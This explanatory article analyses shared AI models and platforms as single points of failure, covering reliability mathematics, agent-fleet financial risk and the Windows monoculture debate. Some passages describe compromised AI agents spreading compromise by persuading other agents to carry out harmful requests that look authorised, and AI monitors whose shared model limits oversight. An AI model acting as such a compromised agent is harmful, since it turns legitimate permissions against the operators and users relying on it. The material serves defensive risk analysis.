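# Shared AI models and platforms as single points of failure

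## What is shared, and how one fault becomes many failures

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops or corrupts everything that depends on it, because no working substitute is in place. The idea comes from engineering, and it has become a concern in artificial intelligence because many organisations now rely on the same few foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains once and many applications then adapt or call. These organisations also share clouds, software libraries and connection standards. Any of these is a shared platform if many otherwise separate users depend on it.

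The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese. A fault in one of these models can "propagate across all applications that depend on it". The report adds that separately developed models may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. It also says that developers and regulators struggle to see everything a given model supports, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult. These statements include no estimate of how often faults spread this way or how much damage they do, and the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), conceded that there was little research on predicting or mitigating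 such failures.

### Monoculture

Monoculture, a word from farming, is the usual term for a state in which many users run the same or nearly the same system and so share its flaws. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compared computers to ecosystems without using the word. It argued that an ecosystem dominated by a few species is prone to fire, infestation and disease, and that a population of identical machines is prone to any attack that works on one of them. It noted that other researchers had seen this by 1989, after the Morris worm, an early internet attack, infected only a few types of machine. By 2003 "monoculture" was in print as a term for software, for instance in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003), which was part of a dispute over dependence on Microsoft.

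Forrest and her colleagues wanted every copy of a program to do the same thing in a different way. They altered a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it added between 8 and 64 random bytes to certain blocks of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program and slowed programs negligibly in their tests. They said the method doesn't protect against flaws in what a program is meant to do. Likewise, if an AI model misreads the same X-ray in every hospital, varying the memory layout of the machines that run it won't help, because the fault is in the model's behaviour.

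### The layers

The first thing shared is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone can then download such an open-weight model and build on it. Alibaba's Qwen family leads these models by a wide margin. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google's models had 418 million for 2026 and Meta's had 227 million. Downloads are a rough measure, since one automated process can fetch the same file many times. A better one is probably the number of derivatives, the models that people make by adapting another model. Constellation Research (2026), quoting the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Each derivative starts from its parent's weights and may inherit its parent's flaws. The Open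 Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that about 200 models, 0.01% of all those on the site, account for nearly half of its downloads. The leaders can change quickly, though. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

Many companies never handle weights. They send requests over the internet to a model that its developer runs, so they share the developer's hosted service. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that 43.8% of US businesses paid Anthropic in August and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Ramp uses data on spending through its own platform, and a firm can appear in both figures, so they measure adoption rather than market share. Estimates of market share conflict. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed large enterprises and put OpenAI at about 56% of their spending on models.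 Menlo Ventures (2025), another investor, measured usage in mid-2025 and put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. But the three companies together hold 77% in Menlo's figures, and 89% in the shares that a16z's respondents expected for 2026, as reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. Paying both doesn't necessarily give a business a backup. One explanation Kharazian offers is that different teams prefer different tools. If the engineers' model goes down, they can't move their work to the sales team's provider unless somebody has built and tested the switch.

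Much of this runs on the cloud, the rented computing beneath the models. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of a $168 billion quarterly market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Amazon lost three points over the year and Google gained three, so the combined share of the top three barely moved, from 62% to 61%. Traffic also has to reach the user, and Cloudflare is by far the largest provider of reverse proxies, the servers that sit between a website and its visitors. *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (W3Techs, 2026) found that 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare's proxy in July, which is 83.9% of the websites that use any such service W3Techs tracks.

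Another shared component is the gateway library, a small piece of software that lets an application use many models through one interface. LiteLLM, a free gateway library, translates requests for more than 100 models into a single format, and Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) found it in 36% of cloud environments. A firm may install a gateway so that it can change models easily, but the gateway then becomes a component that all its models share.

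Connection protocols are agreed rules for connecting models to tools and data. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and its main competitors later adopted. A weakness in a protocol's design will appear in every product that follows it faithfully, whoever wrote the product.

Less is known about training data than about any other layer. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) names similar datasets as one reason models from different developers might fail together. The paper does not quantify the overlap, and leading developers mostly keep their training data private.

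Because the layers build on one another, it is easy to overestimate how diverse a system is. Engineers call the set of systems that a single fault can take down together a failure domain. A hospital that buys models from two companies, but calls both through one gateway and rents one cloud, can still lose access to both models if either the gateway or the cloud fails. Some regulators now directly oversee suppliers that many regulated firms depend on, which they call critical third parties.

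### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is an outage. Requests time out, people notice within minutes, and anyone with a working substitute switches to it.

Wrong outputs are harder to deal with because the system keeps answering without any alert. If a model misses a certain kind of fracture, it misses it everywhere the model is used. A second model helps only to the extent that it errs on different cases. Researchers measure this overlap in errors in two ways. Error correlation is how much two systems' errors coincide beyond what their separate error rates would produce by chance. The all-fail rate is the share of cases on which every system in a group is wrong. In hiring or lending, shared errors can lead to systemic rejection, where every organisation a person applies to turns them down.

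An attacker can also take a shared component over. Chance no longer governs the timing then, and the more people use a component, the better it repays the effort of breaking in. (When attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM in March 2026, they reached more than 2,500 organisations, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026).)

Users can also lose a model they rely on when the supplier withdraws or changes it, even if every machine is working. A company may retire an old version, a government may restrict an export, or an update may give different answers from the version a hospital tested. An organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own computers can keep using the model if it is withdrawn or the developer has an outage. However, its copy still has any flaws in the weights, and the developer cannot repair that copy remotely.

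### Common-mode and cascading failure

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together from one shared cause. For example, if a provider's service goes down, every hospital that uses it loses its AI at the same time. In a cascading failure, trouble spreads from one system to the next through their connections, with no need for a shared cause. If one hospital loses its system and diverts patients to a neighbour, the neighbour's emergency department might fill up and start diverting patients too. This could happen even if every hospital ran a different model.

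The study of systemic risk developed in finance, where the standard case is a cascade of bank failures. Hacker and colleagues argue that AI and large platforms add common exposures that financial definitions do not fully capture. Their scheme separates failures of one widely used model from simultaneous failures of several models, but the second category includes both models that fail from a common cause and models that fail because they are connected. These are better treated separately because they need different remedies. Using diverse models protects against a common cause, but replacing one hospital's model with a different brand may do nothing to stop a cascade, which calls for spare capacity and the ability to cut a connection. A single event can involve both, as when a shared outage sets off a round of diversions.

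### A hundred hospitals

Suppose that each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its AI system on any given day. If each hospital has its own system, which fails for its own reasons, the failures are independent. If all 100 use the same system, a failure affects every hospital at once. Reliability engineers describe the difference with the common-cause fraction, or beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that also affect its backups. It is 0 in the first case, 1 in the second, and somewhere between in real arrangements.

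| On a given day | Independent causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals down | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is down | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more are down | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are down | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |
| Average number down on the worst 1% of days | 4.4 | 100 |

The expected number of hospitals down on a given day is 100 × 0.01 = 1 in both worlds. The chance that all are down together is 0.01¹⁰⁰ in the independent world, which is effectively zero, and 0.01 in the shared world, or three to four days a year. Sharing also brings many more days with no hospital down, because with independent causes at least one is down on 63% of days. The last row is an expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, which differs between the two worlds even though the plain average is the same.

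Whether sharing matters depends on whether joint failure does more harm than the same failures would do separately. Suppose a hospital-day without AI does one unit of harm, however many other hospitals are down. Expected harm is then one unit a day in both worlds, and a health ministry that cares only about averages should be indifferent between them. Now suppose each hospital-day without AI does ten units of harm whenever ten or more hospitals are down at once. Expected harm in the independent world is still about one unit a day, because that many hospitals are almost never down together. In the shared world, it rises to 0.01 × 100 × 10 = 10 units a day.

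An outage that hits many hospitals at once often does more harm than the same outages would do separately. Neighbouring hospitals can take urgent cases from one that is down, but not if they are down too. There may be enough agency staff to do the work by hand at one hospital, but nowhere near enough for a hundred, and the backup product may run on the same cloud. If each site needs hands-on repair, recovery is also slower because the same few engineers have a hundred customers waiting. For other uses, the added harm may be close to nothing. If the AI only drafts discharge letters, for example, each hospital has a day's backlog to clear, which is no harder because other hospitals have one too.

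A hospital sees little of this shared risk when it signs a contract. Its own system is down on 1% of days whether or not other hospitals use the same product, so a buyer who compares downtime has no reason to avoid the one everyone else has bought.

### What sharing buys

The example is unfair to shared platforms because it held the failure rate fixed at 1%. A leading model requires a very large investment before anyone can use it, and a hundred hospitals that split the cost can afford a far better one than each could build alone. Forrest and colleagues, who were arguing for diversity, noted that uniform systems also behave consistently, let software move easily between them, and are simpler to debug and maintain. A shared system also has more users to encounter and report each bug.

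If the shared system is ten times as reliable as the separate ones, it fails on 0.1% of days, and all 100 hospitals go down together about once every 2.7 years. With the tenfold penalty for joint failure, the expected harm is 0.001 × 100 × 10 = 1 unit a day, the same as with independent systems. In this simple setting, the shared platform breaks even when the factor by which it is more reliable equals the penalty factor for joint failure. If it is more reliable than that, it does less harm on average, but each day on which it fails is just as bad.

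The remaining benefit is that when the provider of a hosted model corrects a fault, every customer gets the correction, whereas a hundred separate systems would need a hundred repairs, some of which would never be made. Bengio and colleagues note, however, that repairs after deployment disrupt the operations built on a model, and that current measures of this kind have limited effect. A bad update also reaches every customer. Customers can protect themselves by testing each new version before they accept it, if the provider lets them, but the old fault remains while they test.

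## Probability models of a shared fault

### What backups can achieve

In the hundred-hospital example, the common-cause fraction, β, was either 0 or 1. Even a small β above 0 limits how much backups can help.

If a system fails 1% of the time and 10% of its failures have shared causes (β = 10%), shared causes bring down the system and every similar backup 0.1% of the time, and private causes bring down each one 0.9% of the time. The chance that the system and a single backup are both down is about 0.1% + (0.9%)², or 0.108%. That is almost eleven times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent, even though nine in ten of each system's failures have private causes.

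| Chance that everything is down | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One backup | 0.01% | 0.020% | 0.108% |
| Two backups | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 0.1001% |
| Unlimited backups | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Backups cannot reduce the chance of total failure below β times the failure rate of one system, so they can lower it by at most a factor of 1/β. When β is 10%, the first backup already provides nearly all of that tenfold reduction. A hospital in this position would do better to make its backup share less with the main system, perhaps by moving it to another cloud, than to buy a second backup.

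This matters most where the reliability target is strict. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the software protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and that the British regulator eventually accepted one in 1,000. In theory, two independent programs that each fail once in 100 demands would together meet the stricter target. With β at 10%, the pair would fail about once in 925 demands and miss even the looser target.

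The same arithmetic applies to asking one AI model the same question many times. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares running many calls in parallel with running one call that reasons for longer. In its worked example, the chance that every parallel call fails can't fall below the error rate times the correlation between calls, and that correlation is close to β when failures are rare. If each call is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.4, the floor is 4%. A single call that gets its error rate down to 3% by reasoning for longer therefore fails less often than any number of parallel calls. The paper's experiments tested a different part of its mathematical model, about splitting long tasks between agents, so this floor is still an assumption.

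β is limited because it is one number for every situation. Two medical models may both be right on nearly every clear scan and both wrong on most blurred ones, and β would average the two kinds of scan together.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what happens in N-version programming when some inputs are harder than others. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the finished system takes a majority vote. The hope was that these programs would fail independently, roughly as worn-out hardware parts do.

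Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input, the difficulty θ is the proportion of them whose programs get it wrong. Now pick two programs at random and run both on that input. The first is wrong with probability θ and so is the second, so both are wrong with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives:

chance that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

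The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently. A variance can't be negative, so on average separately written programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Isolating the teams doesn't change this, because they can still find the same inputs difficult.

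Suppose that 10% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the other 90% each cause 1% to fail. The average program fails on 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.059², or 0.35%, of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 2.5%, about seven times as many. Once the first program has failed, the second fails 43% of the time, because the first failure is good evidence that the input is hard.

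Voting helps less than it would if programs failed independently. A majority vote of three programs would then fail on 1.0% of inputs, but in the model it fails on 5.0%, hardly better than the 5.9% for a single program. If 80% of programs failed on each hard input, instead of half, voting would be slightly worse than using one program, with a failure rate of 9.0% for a vote of three against 8.9% for one. With a very large number of programs, the rate would approach 10%, because the majority would be wrong on every hard input.

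Eckhardt and Lee count a failure whenever most of the answers are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ, because they consider critical systems with no human backup. This definition is too strict for some uses of AI. If a radiologist reviews every scan on which two models disagree, the dangerous cases are those where both models give the same wrong answer.

This model also lacks the fixed floor that β creates. In the worked case, all three programs fail together on 1.25% of inputs, and each further program roughly halves that figure. A floor appears only if some inputs make every possible program fail, and it then equals the share of such inputs. A request that depends on a fact missing from every developer's training data might be an example.

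Applying this result to AI requires two cautions. The result is an average over the population of possible programs, so a particular pair can do better or worse. It also assumes that the versions are independent draws from that population. Two AI models are not independent if they learned from overlapping data or if one descends from the other, and they may well fail together more often than the formula predicts. Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data from which to estimate difficulty, and studied its effect by trying different distributions.

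### Making systems fail on different inputs

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes natural diversity, where each team chooses how to work, from forced diversity, where a higher authority requires different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to forced diversity and showed that diverse methods reduce the chance of joint failure. In the extended model, each input has a separate difficulty for each method, and the chance that both programs fail is the product of the two difficulties, averaged over inputs. This equals the chance if the programs failed independently plus the covariance of the difficulties, which measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so joint failure can be less likely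 than it would be under independence.

Suppose programs built by method A fail half the time on one tenth of inputs and 1% of the time on the rest. Programs built by method B have the same failure rates, but the tenth they often fail on is a different one. Each program fails on 5.9% of inputs overall, but an A program and a B program fail together on only 0.11%, less than the 0.35% expected if their failures were independent.

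| Two systems, each wrong on 5.9% of inputs | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| Identical copies | 5.9% |
| Separately built, same hard inputs | 2.5% |
| Independent | 0.35% |
| Different methods, different hard inputs | 0.11% |

Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for hardware, where the operating environment corresponds to the input. If heat makes every pump more likely to fail, redundant pumps will tend to fail on the same hot days. Pairing a pump that is more likely to fail in heat with one that is more likely to fail in cold could in theory make joint failure less likely than if the pumps failed independently.

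It is hard to tell which row of the table applies. Littlewood and colleagues reported that there was no agreement on how much diversity improves reliability, and said that the actual dependence between versions is hard to assess. For AI models, assessing dependence requires measuring how much their errors overlap. A different brand name is weak evidence of a different method.

### A shock that more agents cannot dilute

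These models count failures, but a financial regulator also wants to know how large the losses get. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) addresses that question for fleets of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as moving money or changing code. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own.

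In their basic model each agent's loss has two parts. The ordinary part varies independently from agent to agent, with mean μ. The other part is a shock of average size M, which strikes the whole fleet with probability p because the agents share a foundation model. Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the expected shortfall. If t is the share of worst outcomes that it averages over, and the shock is no more common than t, the shortfall per agent in a very large fleet is:

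expected shortfall = M × p/t + μ

For instance, suppose the shock occurs in 0.1% of periods and adds a loss of 100 per agent to an ordinary loss that averages 1. Among the worst 1% of periods, one in ten contains the shock and has a loss of 101 per agent. The rest have a loss of about 1 per agent, because ordinary losses average out in a large fleet. The shortfall is 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 1 = 11, while the mean over all periods is 1.1.

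The formula doesn't include the number of agents, so with the shared shock the shortfall stays at 11 whether there are ten thousand agents or ten million. Without the shock, a large enough fleet would have a shortfall of 1, the same as its mean. Nagaraj and Lee ran a related simulation with invented dollar amounts. A lone agent needed a buffer of $2,245 to cover its recoverable financial losses 99% of the time. The buffer fell to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent in a fleet of 256 on one model.

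The shortfall of 11 depends heavily on how much of the tail is included, as does the apparent value of diversity. Over the worst 5% of periods the shortfall is 3, and over the worst 0.1% it is 101. Suppose ten different models each serve a tenth of the fleet, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a shock. Each shock then causes an average loss of 10 per agent across the fleet instead of 100, but shocks come ten times as often, so the shortfall over the worst 1% is still 11. Diversity makes losing the whole fleet at once almost impossible, but this benefit appears only further into the tail, where the shortfall over the worst 0.1% of periods falls from 101 to about 11. A regulator who used the 1% figure to judge the value of diversity would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

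### Contagion

Nagaraj and Lee treat cascades separately from shared shocks. They place the agents in a random network where each agent has c connections on average, and a compromised agent passes the compromise along each connection with probability q. One compromised agent therefore directly compromises R = cq others on average.

When R is below 1, the chain dies out. At R = 0.8, a compromise reaches about five agents on average, however large the fleet. When R is above 1, an outbreak can take over a fixed fraction S of the fleet, where S solves S = 1 − e^(−RS). That fraction is 31% at R = 1.2, 64% at 1.6 and 80% at 2. A small change in R therefore matters much more near 1 than elsewhere.

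A fleet's operator can lower R by removing connections, or by running different models so that an exploit written for one often fails on another. Diversity helps against this kind of cascade, though it wouldn't help against one spread by diverted patients. The operator can also divide the fleet into isolated segments. With R = 2 and eight segments, an outbreak that starts in one segment reaches 10% of the fleet instead of 80%. An attacker who gets into all eight segments at once still reaches 80%, so Nagaraj and Lee say that the segments need separate credentials and suppliers as well as separate networks.

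A compromised agent can also persuade another agent to act for it, for example by sending a message that makes a harmful request look authorised. The second agent then carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the spread through technical connections. If technical connections contribute 0.8 and persuasion contributes 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a fleet that looked safe when only technical connections were counted can lose 31% of its agents. Adding the two numbers requires that a persuaded agent can also spread the technical compromise. If it can only pass on the message, the larger number must exceed 1 by itself for the compromise to spread widely, so the fleet in this example is safe.

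### Agents that follow one another

Suppose each agent adds to its own loss a fraction d of its peers' average loss, for example because it copies their trades. A loss of 1 then causes a further loss of d, which causes a further d², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − d). If d is 1/2, all losses double, so the shortfall in the earlier example rises from 11 to 22 and the mean from 1.1 to 2.2. Imitation at a constant rate makes an existing shock worse but can't create one. Without a shared shock, a very large fleet with the same d would have a mean and a shortfall of 2.

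One of Nagaraj and Lee's theorems covers agents that all run different models and face no common shock, but defer to one another more when conditions are bad. Their losses still rise and fall together, however many agents there are. Switching to different models can't remove the effect either, because the agents already run different ones.

In the running example, suppose d is 0.1 normally and 0.6 under stress, and stress occurs in 0.1% of periods. The average loss is then 1.11 in normal periods and 2.5 in stressed ones, and the shortfall over the worst 1% is 1.25, against a mean of 1.11. This excess is small compared with the effect of the shared shock, which raised the shortfall to 11. It becomes serious only if agents under stress copy one another almost completely. The agents also still share a common factor, because stress reaches all of them at the same moment. Splitting them into separate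 groups helps only if the groups come under stress at different times, which a market-wide panic would prevent.

Nobody knows whether AI agents behave like this, and Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference a conjecture. The closest evidence they cite is a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test first run on finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans, which suggests that d is ordinarily low. Models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. An operator's instructions can therefore change d, but nobody has yet run the experiment under time pressure or with degraded information to test whether stress raises it.

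### When the shared component is the better target

In the models so far, the shock arrives by chance. Nagaraj and Lee instead consider an attacker who chooses where to strike, and ask how many users a shared component must have before it is the better target.

Let each dependent agent be worth w to the attacker. If K agents depend on the shared component, a successful strike on it is worth wK, at a cost C that includes the expected punishment. The alternative is a single ordinary target, worth V at a cost c. The attacker prefers the shared component when:

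wK − C > V − c, or equivalently K > (C − c + V)/w

Suppose that for a thief w is 1, an ordinary target is worth 5 and costs 2 to attack, and attacking the shared component costs 30 plus an expected punishment of 10. The threshold is then 40 − 2 + 5 = 43 agents. A saboteur who values all damage ten times as highly and does not fear punishment has a threshold of (30 − 2 + 50)/10 = 7.8, so eight agents are enough. Nagaraj and Lee, using their own invented values, get thresholds of 35.8 for an attacker seeking profit and 4.7 for one seeking disruption.

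Hardening the shared component raises the threshold, but for the thief it rises by only one agent for each extra unit of cost. Deterring this thief from attacking a component with 2,500 dependants, roughly the number of organisations that the LiteLLM attack reached, would require the attack to cost about 2,500 units more than an attack on a single firm.

If attackers also try harder as the platform becomes a more valuable target, p rises with the number of agents, and each new user increases the risk to existing users. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 agents faces a 0.1% chance of a successful attack, and that chance grows in proportion to the fleet. The shortfall per agent is then 11 at 1,000 agents, 21 at 2,000 and 101 at 10,000.

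That conclusion requires the prize to grow with the number of users while the cost of attack stays fixed, and both assumptions are open to doubt. A provider with ten times the customers can afford far more security, and if C grows as fast as wK, the attacker may never cross the threshold. A thief also probably can't take as much from each of 2,500 victims as from a single one. Nagaraj and Lee describe a profit-seeker's gains as bounded, although the threshold formula treats them as proportional to K. The argument is more convincing for a saboteur or a hostile state, which wants the disruption itself.

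Nagaraj and Lee infer that past incidents are a poor guide to the worst case. Most recorded attacks come from criminals looking for easy money, and in the model these criminals avoid the well-defended shared component. The rare attacker who targets it leaves no record until an attack succeeds.

### Does only prevention work?

All the parameters in Nagaraj and Lee's paper are illustrative. Their simulations closely match the formulas, but this only confirms the algebra. They acknowledge that the probability of a fleet-wide shock, the number that matters most, is the hardest to estimate, because there may have been one such event in history or none. Total losses don't show which mechanism is at work, since a shared shock, contagion and imitation all make losses rise together. Telling them apart would take experiments, such as changing which agents can message which others.

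Their main policy claim is that only prevention or less sharing can reduce the risk of irreversible harm. They compare three controls on an agent: review, which catches harmful actions; reversibility, which undoes them; and prevention, which removes the agent's ability to perform them. In one example, irreversible losses of at least $50,000 occur in about 0.6% of sessions. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is therefore at least about $30,000, however much the operator spends on review and reversal. The firm in the example tolerates an average of only $2,500 in those sessions.

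Nagaraj and Lee assume from the start that only prevention, not review, affects irreversible actions, so the theorem partly restates its premise. The result also depends on how they label checks. In their hospital example, a rule that a clinician must sign off on urgent recommendations counts as prevention, though many people would call it review. If every check that stops an action in time counts as prevention, the finding that only prevention stops irreversible actions is unsurprising.

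Their earlier, more realistic simulation doesn't make this assumption, and in it review reduces catastrophes to about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions but no further. At a million sessions a year, that leaves around 660 catastrophes. This is a better argument for prevention than the theorem, because it shows that review can work most of the time and still not be good enough for an irreversible action that agents have a million chances a year to take.

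Adding reviewers may not close the gap if they are AI models too. When monitors share a foundation model, their errors correlate, so averaging their readings can reduce the error only to a certain level, a limit similar to the one on adding backups. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred monitors has only about half less error variance than a single monitor would have, and two monitors are enough to achieve half of that reduction.

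## Economic models of one platform against several

Whether it is worth paying for a second system depends on how often the systems fail together, what diversity costs, and who bears the losses. Security experts debated this at length in the case of Microsoft Windows, long before many organisations shared an AI model.

### The case against Windows

By one estimate, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that this dominance endangered national security. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly published the paper, but said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

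Geer and colleagues argued that only two kinds of attack threaten a whole society. Some hit a unique target, such as air traffic control, which a government can protect by concentrating money and people on it. Others spread from machine to machine, as the Slammer and Nimda worms did. They spread fast because nearly every computer they reach has the same flaws. Spare computers protect against random faults, but a worm that can infect the main computer can also infect an identical spare, so Geer and colleagues concluded that only using different kinds of computer would help. They called a spreading attack a cascade failure, although the shared flaw also makes it a common-cause failure.

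They didn't think updates would solve the problem. A fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited had existed for six months when the worm struck, but many users had not installed it. Microsoft had issued 39 patches in 2003 by mid-September, about one every six days, and few users could keep up.

Geer and colleagues blamed the lack of alternatives on lock-in. Microsoft tied its applications closely to Windows and left the connections between them undocumented, so a company that needed Office also needed Windows. They thought splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would merely create two monopolies. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems, and to let users sue over harm from security flaws. They also proposed that no operating system run on more than 50% of the computers in government or in any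 critical industry.

By the contagion arithmetic, such a cap would stop only the less contagious worms. If a worm can infect only one operating system and computers connect at random, cutting that system's share from 100% to 50% halves R, the number of others that each infected machine infects. A worm with an R of 1.8 drops to 0.9 and dies out. A worm with an R of 10 drops to 5 and still reaches nearly every machine that runs the system, or almost half of all machines. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer later cited work by Sean Gorman that found that outcomes worsened sharply once one platform reached a 43% share. By that measure the proposed cap was too high, but the threshold probably depends on the worm.

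### Replies to the 2003 report

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, came to think the argument had serious gaps. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of at least a billion possible victims. Machines with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus software and updates. He also thought experts could make one system safer than less expert staff could make two.

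Many critics objected to the cost of running several platforms. Dave Aucsmith, in a reply printed with Geer's *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, noted that a company with several platforms must develop its own applications for each. He gave the example of an airline, which standardises its aircraft to save money even though one design fault could ground the whole fleet. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that staff in a mixed office must watch two sets of vulnerabilities. Bradner (2004) accepted that ten unrelated operating systems would leave only about a tenth of an organisation exposed to any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three.

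A column in Communications of the ACM raised the more basic problem that diversity between organisations gives none of them a backup. When a Canadian tax system failed, nobody could submit a return, and running Ireland's system on different software would not have helped. A second Canadian system would have helped only if it applied exactly the same tax rules. Similarly, if hospitals each use a different AI model, a hospital whose model fails gets no backup from the others.

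Ken Birman and Fred Schneider went further and defended monoculture as a security measure. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommended combining it with automated diversity, which randomly changes each copy of a program, as Forrest and colleagues had done with a compiler. The idea came out of a 2007 workshop about a US Air Force plan to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) set out the reasoning, which starts from what attackers will do next.

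Attackers start with the easiest target, which workshop participants believed was usually a badly configured machine. A monoculture helps with this problem because experts can design one secure configuration and apply it everywhere. Attackers will then turn to flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes those attacks worse, and automated diversity is meant to limit them. But attackers can also break into one machine and use it to reach others that trust it. Diversity makes this easier by giving them more ways in. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a way into any given product, the chance of getting into at least one of two unrelated products on a network is 19%.

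In an example from Geer, a company has 5,000 computers, and an infection in one spreads to all of them. If each computer has a 1 in 7,200 chance of catching the infection from outside, the company has a 50% chance of losing them all. If the computers are divided equally between two platforms that can't infect each other, the chance of some infection is still 50%, but the chance of losing every computer falls to 9%, and the average loss falls from 50% of the computers to 29%. If misplaced trust lets infections cross between the platforms, dividing the computers doesn't reduce the losses.

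The Air Force argument has weak points. The workshop based its case for a monoculture on configuration attacks but had no data on how common they were. Automated diversity often turns a takeover into a crash, which is still a problem for an air force that needs its computers running. Geer conceded in ACM Queue that having all computers alike and having them all different each have advantages.

### A firm with a repair queue

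Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, asked how a firm should divide its money among preventing attacks, running more than one kind of software, and repairing computers that fail. Failed computers wait in a queue for repair, so the average wait is longer when more of them fail at once.

When computers have to queue for repair, simultaneous failures cause more downtime than separate ones. Suppose there are two computers and two products, attackers strike each product once a month, and one attack in five exploits a flaw that both products share. An attack has a 50% chance of making a vulnerable computer fail. If both computers are vulnerable to the same attack and one fails, the other has a 60% chance of failing too. Each repair takes a day. With a single repair crew, one failure causes one computer-day of downtime,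 but two at once cause three, because the second computer waits a day before its repair starts.

| Per month | Same software on both | Different software |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate incidents | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Computer-days lost, one repair crew | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| Computer-days lost, two repair crews | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this model, diversity spreads the same number of failures over more incidents, which cuts downtime by 18% when there is one crew. Diversification in insurance or investment usually leaves the expected loss unchanged, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. An earlier version of the model, *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, stressed that diversifying software, by contrast, lowers the expected loss, so even a firm that cares only about averages has a reason to do it.

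Whether diversity wins depends on how often attackers strike each product. Let m be the rate of attacks on the second product relative to the first, c the share of attacks on the first that also work on the second, and A the chance that a vulnerable computer fails when another has just failed. Chen and colleagues proved, for two computers, that diversity is better than using either product alone when:

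(1 + cA)/(1 + A) < m < 1 + (1 − c)A

In the example, A is 0.6 and c is 0.2, so m must lie between 0.70 and 1.48. If the products share most of their flaws and c is 0.8, the range narrows to between 0.93 and 1.12. If they share all their flaws, no range is left. Outside the range, the firm should put both computers on whichever product attackers strike less.

Less popular software will often be the safer choice. Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of using popular software a "monoculture penalty". One firm can avoid the penalty by choosing a rare product, but if every firm chooses that product, it stops being rare.

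Diversity is also not worthwhile if it costs more than the downtime it saves, for instance because staff must learn two systems or because the systems work badly together. Faster repair can also make diversity unnecessary. In the example, a second repair crew cuts downtime to 1.00 without any diversity, and adding diversity then has no further benefit. The repair queue is therefore a weak argument for diversity among hosted AI models, where one repair restores service to every customer, and a better one where engineers must visit each site.

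### Where to put each product, and what variety costs

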